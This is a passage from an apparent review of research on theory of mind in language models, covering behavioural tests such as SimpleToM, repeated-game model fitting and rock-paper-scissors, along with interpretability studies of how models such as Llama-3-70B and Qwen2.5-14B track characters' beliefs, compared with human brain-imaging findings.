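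The full rules again fit best, though less closely. The correlation between GPT-4o's action predictions in the two worlds was only 0.48. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o the action and asked for the missing mental states, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when it had to infer both at once.

The high figure for beliefs may not reflect a general principle. The prompts state what is really in the containers or on the screens, so a model could assume that the character knows this and repeat it as the character's belief. It would then give matching answers in both worlds without reasoning from the action.

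Some of the low figures may also have explanations other than a lack of coherence. An earlier account of the work, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), includes the prompts. One asks which container John *would* take fruit from, and the other asks which screening Alex *should* go to. The second could be a request for advice, and the answer would then depend on the films' real genres rather than Alex's mistaken beliefs about them. Also, fifty steps is little effort for a snack, but 85 minutes is a long wait for a film, and an observer with a single coherent theory could weigh them differently.

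### Checking inferences against predictions

A system might have separate theories for fruit and films, each sound within its own domain. The third study, on consistency, therefore used a strict test and a lenient one to compare GPT-4o's inferences with its predictions within each domain.

In the strict test, the researchers treated GPT-4o's predictions as a forward model and used Bayes' rule to calculate which desires and beliefs those predictions implied. They then correlated these with GPT-4o's answers to direct questions about John's desires or beliefs.

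The lenient test does not require GPT-4o to reason with probabilities. The researchers took the mental state that GPT-4o inferred, put it back into the prediction question and checked whether GPT-4o predicted the action it had been explaining. For example, if John walks to the basket and GPT-4o infers that he likes only apples, it should predict that someone who likes only apples and shares John's beliefs will walk to the basket.

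Neither test requires the model to be right about people, so a system with a coherent but non-human theory of mind could pass both.

GPT-4o failed the strict test. In ContainerWorld, its inferences did not correlate positively with the ones its predictions implied. In MovieWorld, according to the 2025 account, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs, and 0.13 for both together. We would expect a correlation near zero for beliefs if GPT-4o was repeating the real genres, which do not affect the calculation.

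The lenient results are harder to interpret. In MovieWorld, the inferred state led back to the observed action 84% of the time for desires, 81% for beliefs and 89% for both. Picking mental states at random would succeed half the time, because each state leads to one of two actions and the questions use both actions equally. The 2025 account calls the agreement "striking", while the 2026 paper counts anything well short of 100% as failure.

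But even a perfectly consistent observer could score below 100%, because the questions pair every set of facts with both actions, including some actions that make no sense. Under the full rules, somebody who likes both fruits never walks to the basket, since the box is certain to hold something he likes. In prompts where he does walk to the basket, no belief about the containers can explain it. One in six belief questions is like this, so an observer who followed the rules exactly would score 83%. Questions about beliefs and desires together do not have this problem, so GPT-4o's 89% on them is a real but modest shortfall.

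The strict test also has weaknesses. It assumes how likely each mental state was beforehand, so a model that started from different assumptions would fail even if it reasoned perfectly. Actions that nearly every mental state would produce, such as taking the box, reveal little, so the expected answers hardly vary and small errors can hide the variation. The researchers also read GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities of individual tokens, and because "dislikes" is split into two tokens, they overestimated its probability. They doubt that this affected the conclusions, since the same flaw was present in every task.

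All the results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning in writing first. Muchovej and colleagues predict that other language models will do similarly.

Muchovej and colleagues also report no answers from people. "Human theory of mind" in these studies is a set of rules, and nobody checked whether people's fruit predictions match their film predictions, or whether the mental states people infer from actions are consistent with the actions they would predict from those states. There is some reason to doubt that people are this consistent. In Baker and colleagues' 2009 maze experiments, the model that fitted people's judgements about past goals assumed much less reliable agents than the one that fitted their predictions of future routes. If people also assumed less reliable agents when inferring than when predicting in ContainerWorld, they might fail the strict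 test too. GPT-4o's failure is therefore evidence that it lacked a unified theory of minds, which is what Muchovej and colleagues were testing, but not that it differs from people.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

A person who expects rain usually takes an umbrella. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that we cannot assume language models act on their predictions in the same way, because a model may predict what someone will do and then act as if it had made no such prediction. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict other agents, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them.

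Their simplest example is rock-paper-scissors, in which paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1:

| | Partner plays rock | Partner plays paper | Partner plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between the points a player could have won and the points it won. A model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. If that move is rock, the best response is always paper, which wins 1 point a round. Playing each move a third of the time wins nothing on average, so its regret is 1 per round. Such play makes sense against a clever opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but it is a poor response to a partner that only plays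 rock.

They measured literal theory of mind by having the model predict the partner's next move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that counts the partner's past moves and learns which responses earn rewards.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
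| Counting program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played no better than chance. The model in the last row, a smaller one trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, played slightly better than the counting program even though its stated predictions were wrong a third of the time. Neither model chose its moves using the predictions that the researchers collected.

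However, part of the gap comes from how the researchers asked. Mixtral was 97% correct when it only had to continue a record of the game, 60% when they asked it the same thing as a question, and 34%, about chance, when they asked it to reason first. Continuing "rock, rock, rock" with another "rock" is also one of the easiest predictions to make, and it requires no idea of what the partner wants or thinks.

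A model can also play poorly for reasons other than failing to understand its partner. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to do, leaving nothing to infer, its regret was still 0.24, three times that of the counting program. Removing the table of payoffs and urging the model to maximise its score reduced this to 0.10, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what beats what from a long prompt. The distilled model's success was fragile, as its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91 when its partner responded to previous moves instead of repeating a single move.

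### Mary and the mouldy crisps

The same separation appears in stories as well as in games. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody is unaware of an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which would signal that what a character knows matters.

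Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models nearly always recognised that Mary did not know about the mould, but many predicted that she would report it. GPT-4o scored 15% when judging her behaviour. This is far below chance, so it was systematically answering as though she knew what the reader knows, not guessing. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did worse on both later questions than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from the year before.

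Gu and colleagues also looked at how the errors arose. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control. It never mentioned that the neighbour could not see the snake.

Reminding models of their own answers about awareness improved their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 83% on behaviour but only 42% on judgement. This suggests that the models could often reason from a belief to an action but did not recognise that the belief was relevant. The pattern fits well with Wagner and colleagues' distinction between deciding to think about someone's mental states and working out what they are.

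A later study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), gave three open models various kinds of help to try to determine whether they lacked an ability or had it but failed to use it. Llama-3.1-8B was 99.4% correct about awareness but only 28.9% correct about behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and a brief round of training on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7%. Putting the related question and answer in the prompt instead raised it to 66.0%, but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had a general ability that it was simply not using, help that improved its score on behaviour should not have lowered its score on judgement.

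Saxena and colleagues caution that if help raises a score, the original score understated what the model could achieve, but the help may have supplied some of the missing knowledge. If help fails, different help might have worked. The gap also varied between tests. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, the difference between recognising attitudes and reasoning about beliefs was at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a test of how mental states change over time, one model did better on the supposedly harder questions. *DialToM* (2026) lists another test, RecToM, on which models showed a gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour, so the effect is not limited to Gu and colleagues' stories.

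Its size is less certain. For the same Llama-3.1-8B, Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. Both studies found a large gap between awareness and behaviour, but on judgement Gu and colleagues found performance near chance, while Saxena and colleagues found consistent error. They scored the model by the probability it gave to each possible answer, which may explain some of the difference.

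The number of tokens a reasoning model produces before it answers is another clue to its process, much as response times are with people. If the model first works out what Mary knows, then what she would do, and then whether it was reasonable, judging her should take the most tokens. *Applying theory of mind* (Gu, 2024) reports that o1-preview used an average of 486 tokens on awareness, 536 on behaviour and 605 on judgement. The order fits this prediction, but the differences are small, and a model may spend extra tokens on considerations unrelated to what Mary knows.

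Gu and colleagues compared models with people on a sample of 50 stories and report that people's answers were more consistent across the three kinds of question. The ContainerWorld studies lack such a comparison. This one somewhat favours people, though, because the researchers started with 3,600 stories and kept only those for which three human checkers all agreed that the predicted action made sense if, and only if, the character was unaware. Stories on which people's answers would have been inconsistent were therefore unlikely to be kept.

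People sometimes fail to use what they know about others. Gu and colleagues cite the psychologist Ian Apperly's discussion of experiments in which adults follow instructions from a "director" who cannot see some of the objects that they can. The adults often reach for an object hidden from the director, although they could easily say that it is hidden. Riemer and colleagues assume that people act on their predictions. The difference between people and models may be one of degree.

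### Fitting models of thought to games

Questions about Mary show whether a belief affects an answer, but not how a player forms beliefs about an opponent over time. To study the latter, psychologists use repeated games. They write several procedures a player might be following as sets of equations, then see which one best predicts the player's moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models. "Mentalization" means using theory of mind.

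The first game is the inspection game, in which the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when the employer does not. Each player played 150 rounds against the same computer program, which acted as the employer, but the researchers told the human players that their opponent was a real person. The program tracks how often the employee works and accounts for how its own past choices affect the employee, so a player who falls into a pattern will lose.

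Sohail and colleagues compared four accounts of how a player chooses:

- **Fixed rate.** The player works a certain proportion of the time and learns nothing.
- **Reward learning.** The player repeats whatever has paid well and takes no account of the employer.
- **First-order beliefs.** The player estimates how likely the employer is to inspect, from what the employer has done so far, and responds to that.
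- **Second-order beliefs.** The player also considers what the employer must now expect of *her*, given what she has just done.

The last two differ by one term. Let p be the player's estimate of the probability that the employer will not inspect. With first-order beliefs, she revises it after each round:

new p = p + η(A − p)

A is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if the employer did, and η (eta) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5, η is 0.3 and the employer does not inspect, p rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and shirking looks more attractive. With second-order beliefs, she adds a correction:

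new p = p + η(A − p) + κ(B − q)

B is 1 if she has just worked and 0 if she shirked, q is her estimate of the probability the employer gave to her working, and κ (kappa) is the weight she gives to this correction. If q is 0.2, κ is 0.1 and she worked, the employer will have been pleasantly surprised and is less likely to inspect next time, so p rises further, to 0.73. If she shirked, p is 0.63. When κ is 0, the correction disappears and only first-order beliefs remain.

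The researchers chose among the four accounts by estimated accuracy in cross-validation rather than by fit to past choices. They then simulated the game using the chosen account and checked whether the simulated players worked and switched as often as the real ones, because the best of the four could still be a poor account.

All the language models except GPT-5, which reasons before answering anyway, played under two conditions. They either simply chose or had to predict the employer's move before choosing ("predict first").

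| Player | Winning account | Worked: actual | Worked: simulated | Switched: actual | Switched: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Second-order | 33.6% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | Second-order | 34.3% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reward learning | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, predict first | Second-order | 46.6% | 43.6% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek | Reward learning | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
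| DeepSeek, predict first | First-order | 39.6% | 34.2% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fixed rate | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predict first | Second-order | 23.4% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 29.2% |

Reward learning was the best-fitting account of DeepSeek's choices, but in simulations a reward learner worked about two thirds of the time, while DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round. DeepSeek was therefore not learning from rewards in the way the equations describe, and it barely responded to the game.

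Asking the models to predict the opponent's move before choosing changed both their scores and which accounts best fit their choices. The researchers had instructed the models to form a belief about the opponent and then act, so this result is a useful check that the equations can detect a deliberate change. For the same reason, it is little evidence of what the models would do unprompted. A second-order account can also fit best when the player predicts its opponent badly. Gemini's predictions of the employer's move were significantly worse than chance.

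The second-order account best predicted the choices of both people and GPT-5, which earned about as much as people did and had not been told to predict anything. The simulation reproduced how often GPT-5 worked but not how often it changed its choice, so the second-order equations miss something about GPT-5 that they capture about people. Yet the evidence for second-order beliefs is less decisive for people. On the researchers' measure of predictive accuracy, the second-order account beat the fixed-rate one by 60 points for people (standard error 26) and by 1,153 for GPT-5 (standard error 40).

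### Adapting to cleverer opponents

Rock-paper-scissors tested whether players could adjust to opponents who reasoned at different depths. A level-0 opponent follows its own habits, a level-1 opponent assumes that the player follows habits, and a level-2 opponent assumes that the player is at level 1. The best policy is to reason exactly one level above the opponent. For example, a player who has mostly played rock should expect a level-1 opponent to play paper, and switch to scissors.

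People played 40 rounds against each of three programs, at levels 0, 1 and 2. Each run of a language model faced only one program, and the researchers later combined runs in threes to make artificial "players" comparable with people. They replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models tend to favour some of the usual names.

The most elaborate account, CHASE, describes a player who keeps estimating the opponent's level of reasoning and adapts to it. It fit best for people and for DeepSeek. When DeepSeek had to predict first, the simpler first-order account fit best, so this instruction did not make its play more sophisticated here, although it had in the inspection game. For GPT-5, the best fit was ToMk, which describes a player who also reasons through several levels but adjusts its confidence in each by a rule of thumb instead of Bayes' rule.

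As their opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly, DeepSeek's fell steeply and GPT-5's rose. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three programs. Using CHASE to estimate what each player believed, Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above whichever opponent it faced. People clearly managed this against level 0, partly against level 1 and not against level 2. These estimates exclude the 45% of rounds in which no belief was dominant. By the same estimates, players who adapted more often did not score significantly higher in any group.

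### What a shared formula shows

Even if the same equations best describe a person and a machine, the two may not think alike, because one set of equations can fit very different players if it has settings for both. In the inspection game, people and GPT-5 had the same best-fitting equations, but DeepSeek did not. In rock-paper-scissors, people shared their best-fitting equations with DeepSeek instead, although DeepSeek played far worse than people and GPT-5 far better. Nearly half of the people, 80 of 184, reasoned at the deepest level that CHASE allows, compared with fewer than 2% of DeepSeek's players.

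Even if different models best describe the moves of people and GPT-5, this does not establish that they use different processes. CHASE fitted GPT-5's moves as closely as ToMk did, but ranked lower because it has five adjustable parameters to ToMk's three, and the comparison penalises the extra ones. This penalty is a sensible way to choose between descriptions, but the apparent contrast between people and GPT-5 depends on it.

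A winning account has also beaten only the alternatives included in the comparison, and different steps can produce the same choices. The equations for the inspection game describe a player who carries a running estimate from round to round, but the language models received a list of the last ten rounds before each choice. With a learning rate of 0.3, everything older than the last ten rounds contributes less than 3% to the running estimate (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A player who remembers one number and a player who rereads ten results could therefore behave almost identically. Fitting the equations to their choices cannot distinguish them, although they use different algorithms in Marr's sense.

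Among people, differences between individuals supported the interpretation of the parameters. Participants with a higher κ switched more often and earned more, and those with a higher η followed the employer's last move more closely, as expected if the parameters measure what their names suggest. Runs of a language model are nearly identical, so there was little variation to analyse. A hundred runs of GPT-5 give a precise measure of its behaviour but can't replace a sample of a hundred different participants.

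Fitting models to choices is most convincing when it rules out an explanation. A player who ignored the employer could not easily produce GPT-5's pattern of play, so it is unlikely that GPT-5 was only repeating moves that had worked well. It is less clear whether GPT-5 attributed thoughts to the employer. The opponents were programs that followed fixed rules. A player could notice that the program tended to beat the player's most frequent move, and exploit that pattern without attributing any thoughts to the program.

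GPT-5's advantage over people in rock-paper-scissors is also partly due to the test conditions. People had three seconds for each move and had to remember earlier rounds, while GPT-5 received the recent history as a list and had no time limit. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list, or the models the same constraints, would make the comparison fairer.

Even with equal conditions, playing better than people would be different from playing like them. GPT-5 judged its opponents' level more accurately than people did, which is useful in a negotiator or a card player. In a system meant to predict how people will play, that greater accuracy is a mismatch with human behavior. Most people failed to adapt to the level-2 program, so a faithful model of them would have failed too.

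## Tracing belief reasoning inside language models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define the network, researchers can examine the model's calculations directly instead of inferring its procedure from its answers and choices.

### Changing one part of the calculation

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through dozens of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in every list. The running total for a token is its residual stream. After the last layer, the residual stream of the final token determines which word comes next, so information about Sally can affect that word only if it has reached the final token by then.

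Only attention heads move information from one token to another, and each layer has several dozen of them. A head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier one. When a query and a key match well, the head copies information from the earlier token into the current token's residual stream. Researchers say the head "attends" to the earlier token.

Researchers can study these numbers by training a small program, called a probe, to read a character's belief from them. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model on two stories that differ in one respect and saves its internal state from the first. She then reruns the second story, replacing one piece of the model's internal state with the corresponding piece from the first. If the answer changes as predicted,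 that piece carried information that the model uses.

A patch can also push the model towards another answer without changing its final choice, so researchers often measure the size of the push. Before softmax turns them into probabilities, the model's outputs are raw scores called logits. Let L be a word's logit before the patch and L′ its logit afterwards:

score = (L′(new answer) − L′(old answer)) − (L(new answer) − L(old answer))

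Suppose "basket" has a logit of 14 and "box" a logit of 10, and a patch changes these to 12 and 13. The score for "box" is (13 − 12) − (10 − 14) = 5. Each logit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the patch would change the odds from about 55 to 1 for "basket" to nearly 3 to 1 for "box".

### Lookbacks in a restaurant story

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching to study Llama-3-70B, Meta's open 80-layer model. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The right answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what Bob believes the cup contains, unless the story adds that he can see what Carla does.

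Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model finds "coffee" in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of mention. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. It copies the labels of the character and the container to the token for the drink. The token "coffee" now carries "second character" and "second container" alongside its own label, "second drink".
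3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels pass to the final token. There, attention heads find the drink with the same two labels and retrieve its label, "second drink".
4. Later heads use that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals by the model a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where the guest carries a numbered ticket instead of the coat and the attendant matches the number to a hook.

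To test the last step, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea" instead of "coffee". They then copied the final token's internal state from this story into the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, as expected if the state already contains the word by then. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. It did so because the copied state carried the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

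The researchers tested the second step by reversing the order of the two sentences, so that "beer" came second. In the original story, they replaced the internal states of "beer" and "coffee" with the same words' states from the reversed story, which changed the words' labels but not the words themselves. The question still called for the drink belonging to the second character and the second container, and the model now answered "beer". Each test used 80 pairs of stories, and together the tests show where the model holds each piece of information.

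| Information | Where the model holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the character and container | Their own tokens | 20–34 |
| Copies of those labels, with the drink's label | The drink's token | 33–38 |
| Label of the right drink | The final token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | The final token | After 56 |

Another lookback handles what characters see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates a label for that sentence and copies it to the question. Matching the two copies lets the model retrieve something about Carla, probably her order label, and so answer as if Bob knows about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could see the other. In layers 10 to 23, patching only the sentence about seeing changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. After layer 31,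 patching only the question and answer tokens had the same effect. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone but both together did, as we would expect if the label exists in two copies that have to match.

Memorising stories and their answers would not easily explain the "beer" result, because the model combined a label from one story with a drink from another. The account also held for two other models, Llama-3.1-405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

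But the stories made the task easier than the Sally-Anne test in two ways. The prompt told the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, a principle that a child has to supply herself. And Bob is ignorant of what is in the cup rather than mistaken about it. To study mistaken beliefs, Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the tests on BigToM, the set of generated stories based on inverse planning. They found similar steps at similar layers, but the model stored the labels in different parts of the residual stream. The steps may therefore be general, even though the model does not carry them out with a single shared mechanism.

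The lookbacks are closer to searching a single list of events than to keeping a separate map for each character. Llama-3-70B prepared for questions by attaching labels as it processed the text, but it retrieved the drink only after the question specified whose belief it was about.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) uses stories in which characters hold mistaken beliefs. Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In the true-belief version, Alice watches Bob move the truck.

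To test whether the model solves this with a mechanism specific to beliefs or a more general one, the researchers wrote two other tasks with the same structure. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the picture. In the other, a short Python program changes the list `a`, and the question is what `b` contains afterward. `b` keeps its old contents if the program set `b = a.copy()`, but changes along with `a` if it set `b = a`, because both names then refer to the same list.

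They patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time, using pairs of stories designed to distinguish heads that might carry the answer from heads that might carry whether Alice's belief was outdated. In some pairs, her belief was outdated in only one story, but the locations were arranged so that the right answer was Elm Avenue in both. Patching a head that carried only the answer would then change nothing, while patching one that carried "her belief is outdated" should push the model towards Juniper Lane. In other pairs, her belief was outdated in both stories and only the locations differed.

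The two kinds of story pair revealed largely different heads. The heads that detected whether a belief matched reality were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When the stories in a pair differed in both respects, the effect of patching each head was close to the sum of its effects in the separate tests, with a correlation of 0.98. The same division appeared in Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google.

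The divergence heads were also much the same across tasks. With negative scores set to zero, the pattern of effects across all heads correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. This suggests that the divergence heads are not specialised for minds, since they were also involved in the task about a Python variable.

Similar patterns could still involve different signals, so Sahin and colleagues tried using the signal from one task in another. They took 22 divergence heads and calculated the average difference in each head's output between outdated and up-to-date cases. Adding that difference to the heads' output while the model answered questions about beliefs should push it towards the other answer. Differences from belief stories moved the answer by 20.9 logits more than random changes of the same size did, those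 from photographs by 23.2, and those from code by 15.6. Photographs had a larger effect than belief stories even though the researchers had calculated the belief differences from the same prompts they tested them on, which should have favoured beliefs. The table shows each effect as a percentage of what the task's own signal achieved.

| Task the model was answering | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
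|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The transfer is uneven. Signals from stories had only about 40% of the normal effect on code, so the model uses a shared component for all three tasks but does not treat them identically.

The divergence signal seems to work partly by changing where the retrieval heads attend. On false-belief stories, these heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. When the researchers removed the signal just before the retrieval heads, most of the attention to the two locations moved to the current one. But the answer changed to the current location in only 5% of these stories, so the model must have other ways of reaching the answer. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had a larger effect: it changed the answer to the old location in 31%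 of cases.

A simpler possible explanation is that the heads register position. In all the stories, the outdated answer is the location mentioned first, so a head that registered "use the first location" would look like one that registered an outdated belief. The code task let the researchers vary position separately. In one set of programs, the pattern of which inputs the heads represented similarly matched the difference between copied and shared lists far better than it matched position. In a more varied set, it matched position better. Sahin and colleagues then patched the heads between programs in which the answer was in the same position, and the effects were nearly as large as before. Position therefore cannot account for the heads' influence on the answer, though the heads may carry some information about position.

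"Divergence" may be too broad a name for what these heads detect. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list are all out of date, but a belief can be false without ever having been true. Someone who reads "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn has a false belief about its contents, but the model has no earlier state of the bag to retrieve. Sahin and colleagues' stories did not include such cases. If the heads play no part in them, their signal would be better described as tracking whether information is old or current than whether it is true or false.

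### Beliefs and photographs in the human brain

Autistic children's results differ between the photograph and false-belief tasks, which suggests that people solve the two in somewhat different ways. Brain imaging suggests the same. In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) scanned 21 adults while they read 12 stories about beliefs and 12 about photographs, drawings or maps that no longer matched reality. The right temporoparietal junction, an area of the brain's surface above and behind the right ear, responded more to the belief stories. Participants answered the belief questions slightly faster, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the stronger response.

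Other laboratories have found the same difference. *Taking common ground into account* reports it in both temporoparietal junctions and in two regions near the midline. The difference is reliable enough that researchers use it to locate a person's theory-of-mind regions before studying something else, as in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*.

It is less clear what the difference means. One suggestion is that the area redirects attention. It also responds when a target appears somewhere unexpected, and a reader who thinks about Alice's false belief has to turn attention away from where the truck really is. Jason Mitchell scanned the same people on attention and belief tasks and reported that the active regions overlapped. Scholz and colleagues repeated the comparison with finer images and found that the two peaks of activity were 6 to 10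 millimetres apart, with little overlap. That distance is about two image elements in Mitchell's scans, which could easily have blurred neighbouring regions together. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* makes predictions that imply another problem for the attention account. Readers also have to turn their attention away from reality when a story involves an outdated photograph, so the account predicts that the area will respond equally to both kinds of story.

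Another suggestion is that the area represents perspectives of any kind. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes research linking it to both mental and non-mental perspectives. The photograph may also be a poor comparison. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* quotes two stories about an ice cream van. In one, Julia doesn't see the van turn off towards the town hall. In the other, she photographs it by a pond before it moves to the market place. Her belief is wrong about where the van is now, but her photograph correctly shows where it was when she took it. Greater activity for the belief could therefore reflect the conflict between two views of the present, rather than the fact that one of them is mental.

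If the usual interpretation is right, people have some machinery that responds specifically to beliefs, while the divergence heads in Qwen2.5-14B do not distinguish Alice from a camera. According to Sahin and colleagues, Branden Bio and colleagues reported in 2022 that activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects what a person believes but not whether the belief is true. The divergence heads do almost the reverse, registering whether a belief is outdated but not which location it concerns.

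However, each method is biased towards the result it produced. Brain researchers subtract the response to photographs from the response to beliefs, which removes whatever the two tasks have in common. People may well use some general process for outdated information too, but the subtraction would not reveal it. Sahin and colleagues looked for heads that the tasks share, and acknowledge that the model may also have belief-specific parts they did not find. Scans also show only that an area is active, whereas patching shows that a head affects the answer.

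### Stated beliefs, inferred beliefs and training

When a text states what a character believes, a model can report that belief without inferring it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared stated and inferred beliefs in open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In one set of prompts, the text states that Anna believes the cup is blue. In the other, two characters paint the cup different colours, and an observer sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about what the observer believed in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer.

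Steele and colleagues found that a small part of the residual stream controlled the colour in the model's answer, and that this part was much the same whether the belief was stated or inferred. It also controlled the answer when the question was about the cup's real colour, so it represented a colour and not specifically a belief.

A different part, at the end of the question, determined whether the model gave the believed colour or the real one. When Steele and colleagues copied this part from a prompt about another object in another colour, the model switched from giving the cup's real colour to giving the colour Anna believed it to be. It never gave the other object's colour. Like the lookback and the divergence signal, this part affected which stored information the model used without containing that information.

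Such results need some caution, because a search for a part of the network that changes the answer may find one the model does not normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore removed the part that selects the believed colour, without copying in anything else. In OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Removing other parts of the same size had almost no effect.

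The difference between stated and inferred beliefs also matters for studies of training. Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can see when an ability appears. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. One of its projects was to trace belief reasoning in Pythia-1B, a small research model. A typical prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model must then say either where James thinks the final is or where it really is.

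Switching off a single attention head reduced accuracy about James's belief from 86% to 34% and had little effect on accuracy about reality. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy about reality from 78% to 21%, while accuracy about James's belief rose to 100%. The model could report his belief by step 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Its ability to give the real location in spite of his belief developed later and more gradually. In both cases, switching off the relevant heads did more damage as the ability improved, which suggests that the heads and the abilities developed together.

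What Wang and colleagues call a mechanism theory of belief may mostly describe copying. A model that repeats the only city in the prompt will correctly report what James thinks, even if it doesn't represent beliefs at all. It will also be wrong about reality unless something overrides the copying, which the other three heads may do. That would explain why James's belief became easier to report when those heads were off.

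Behavioural evidence from Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) supports this reading. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, they tested saved copies of Pythia and OLMo 2 on stories where the model has to infer the belief. Pythia models of every size tested stayed at about chance throughout training. If Pythia-1B could report a stated belief by step 2,000 but no Pythia model tested learned to infer an unstated one, the head that Wang and colleagues found is probably not enough for false-belief reasoning.

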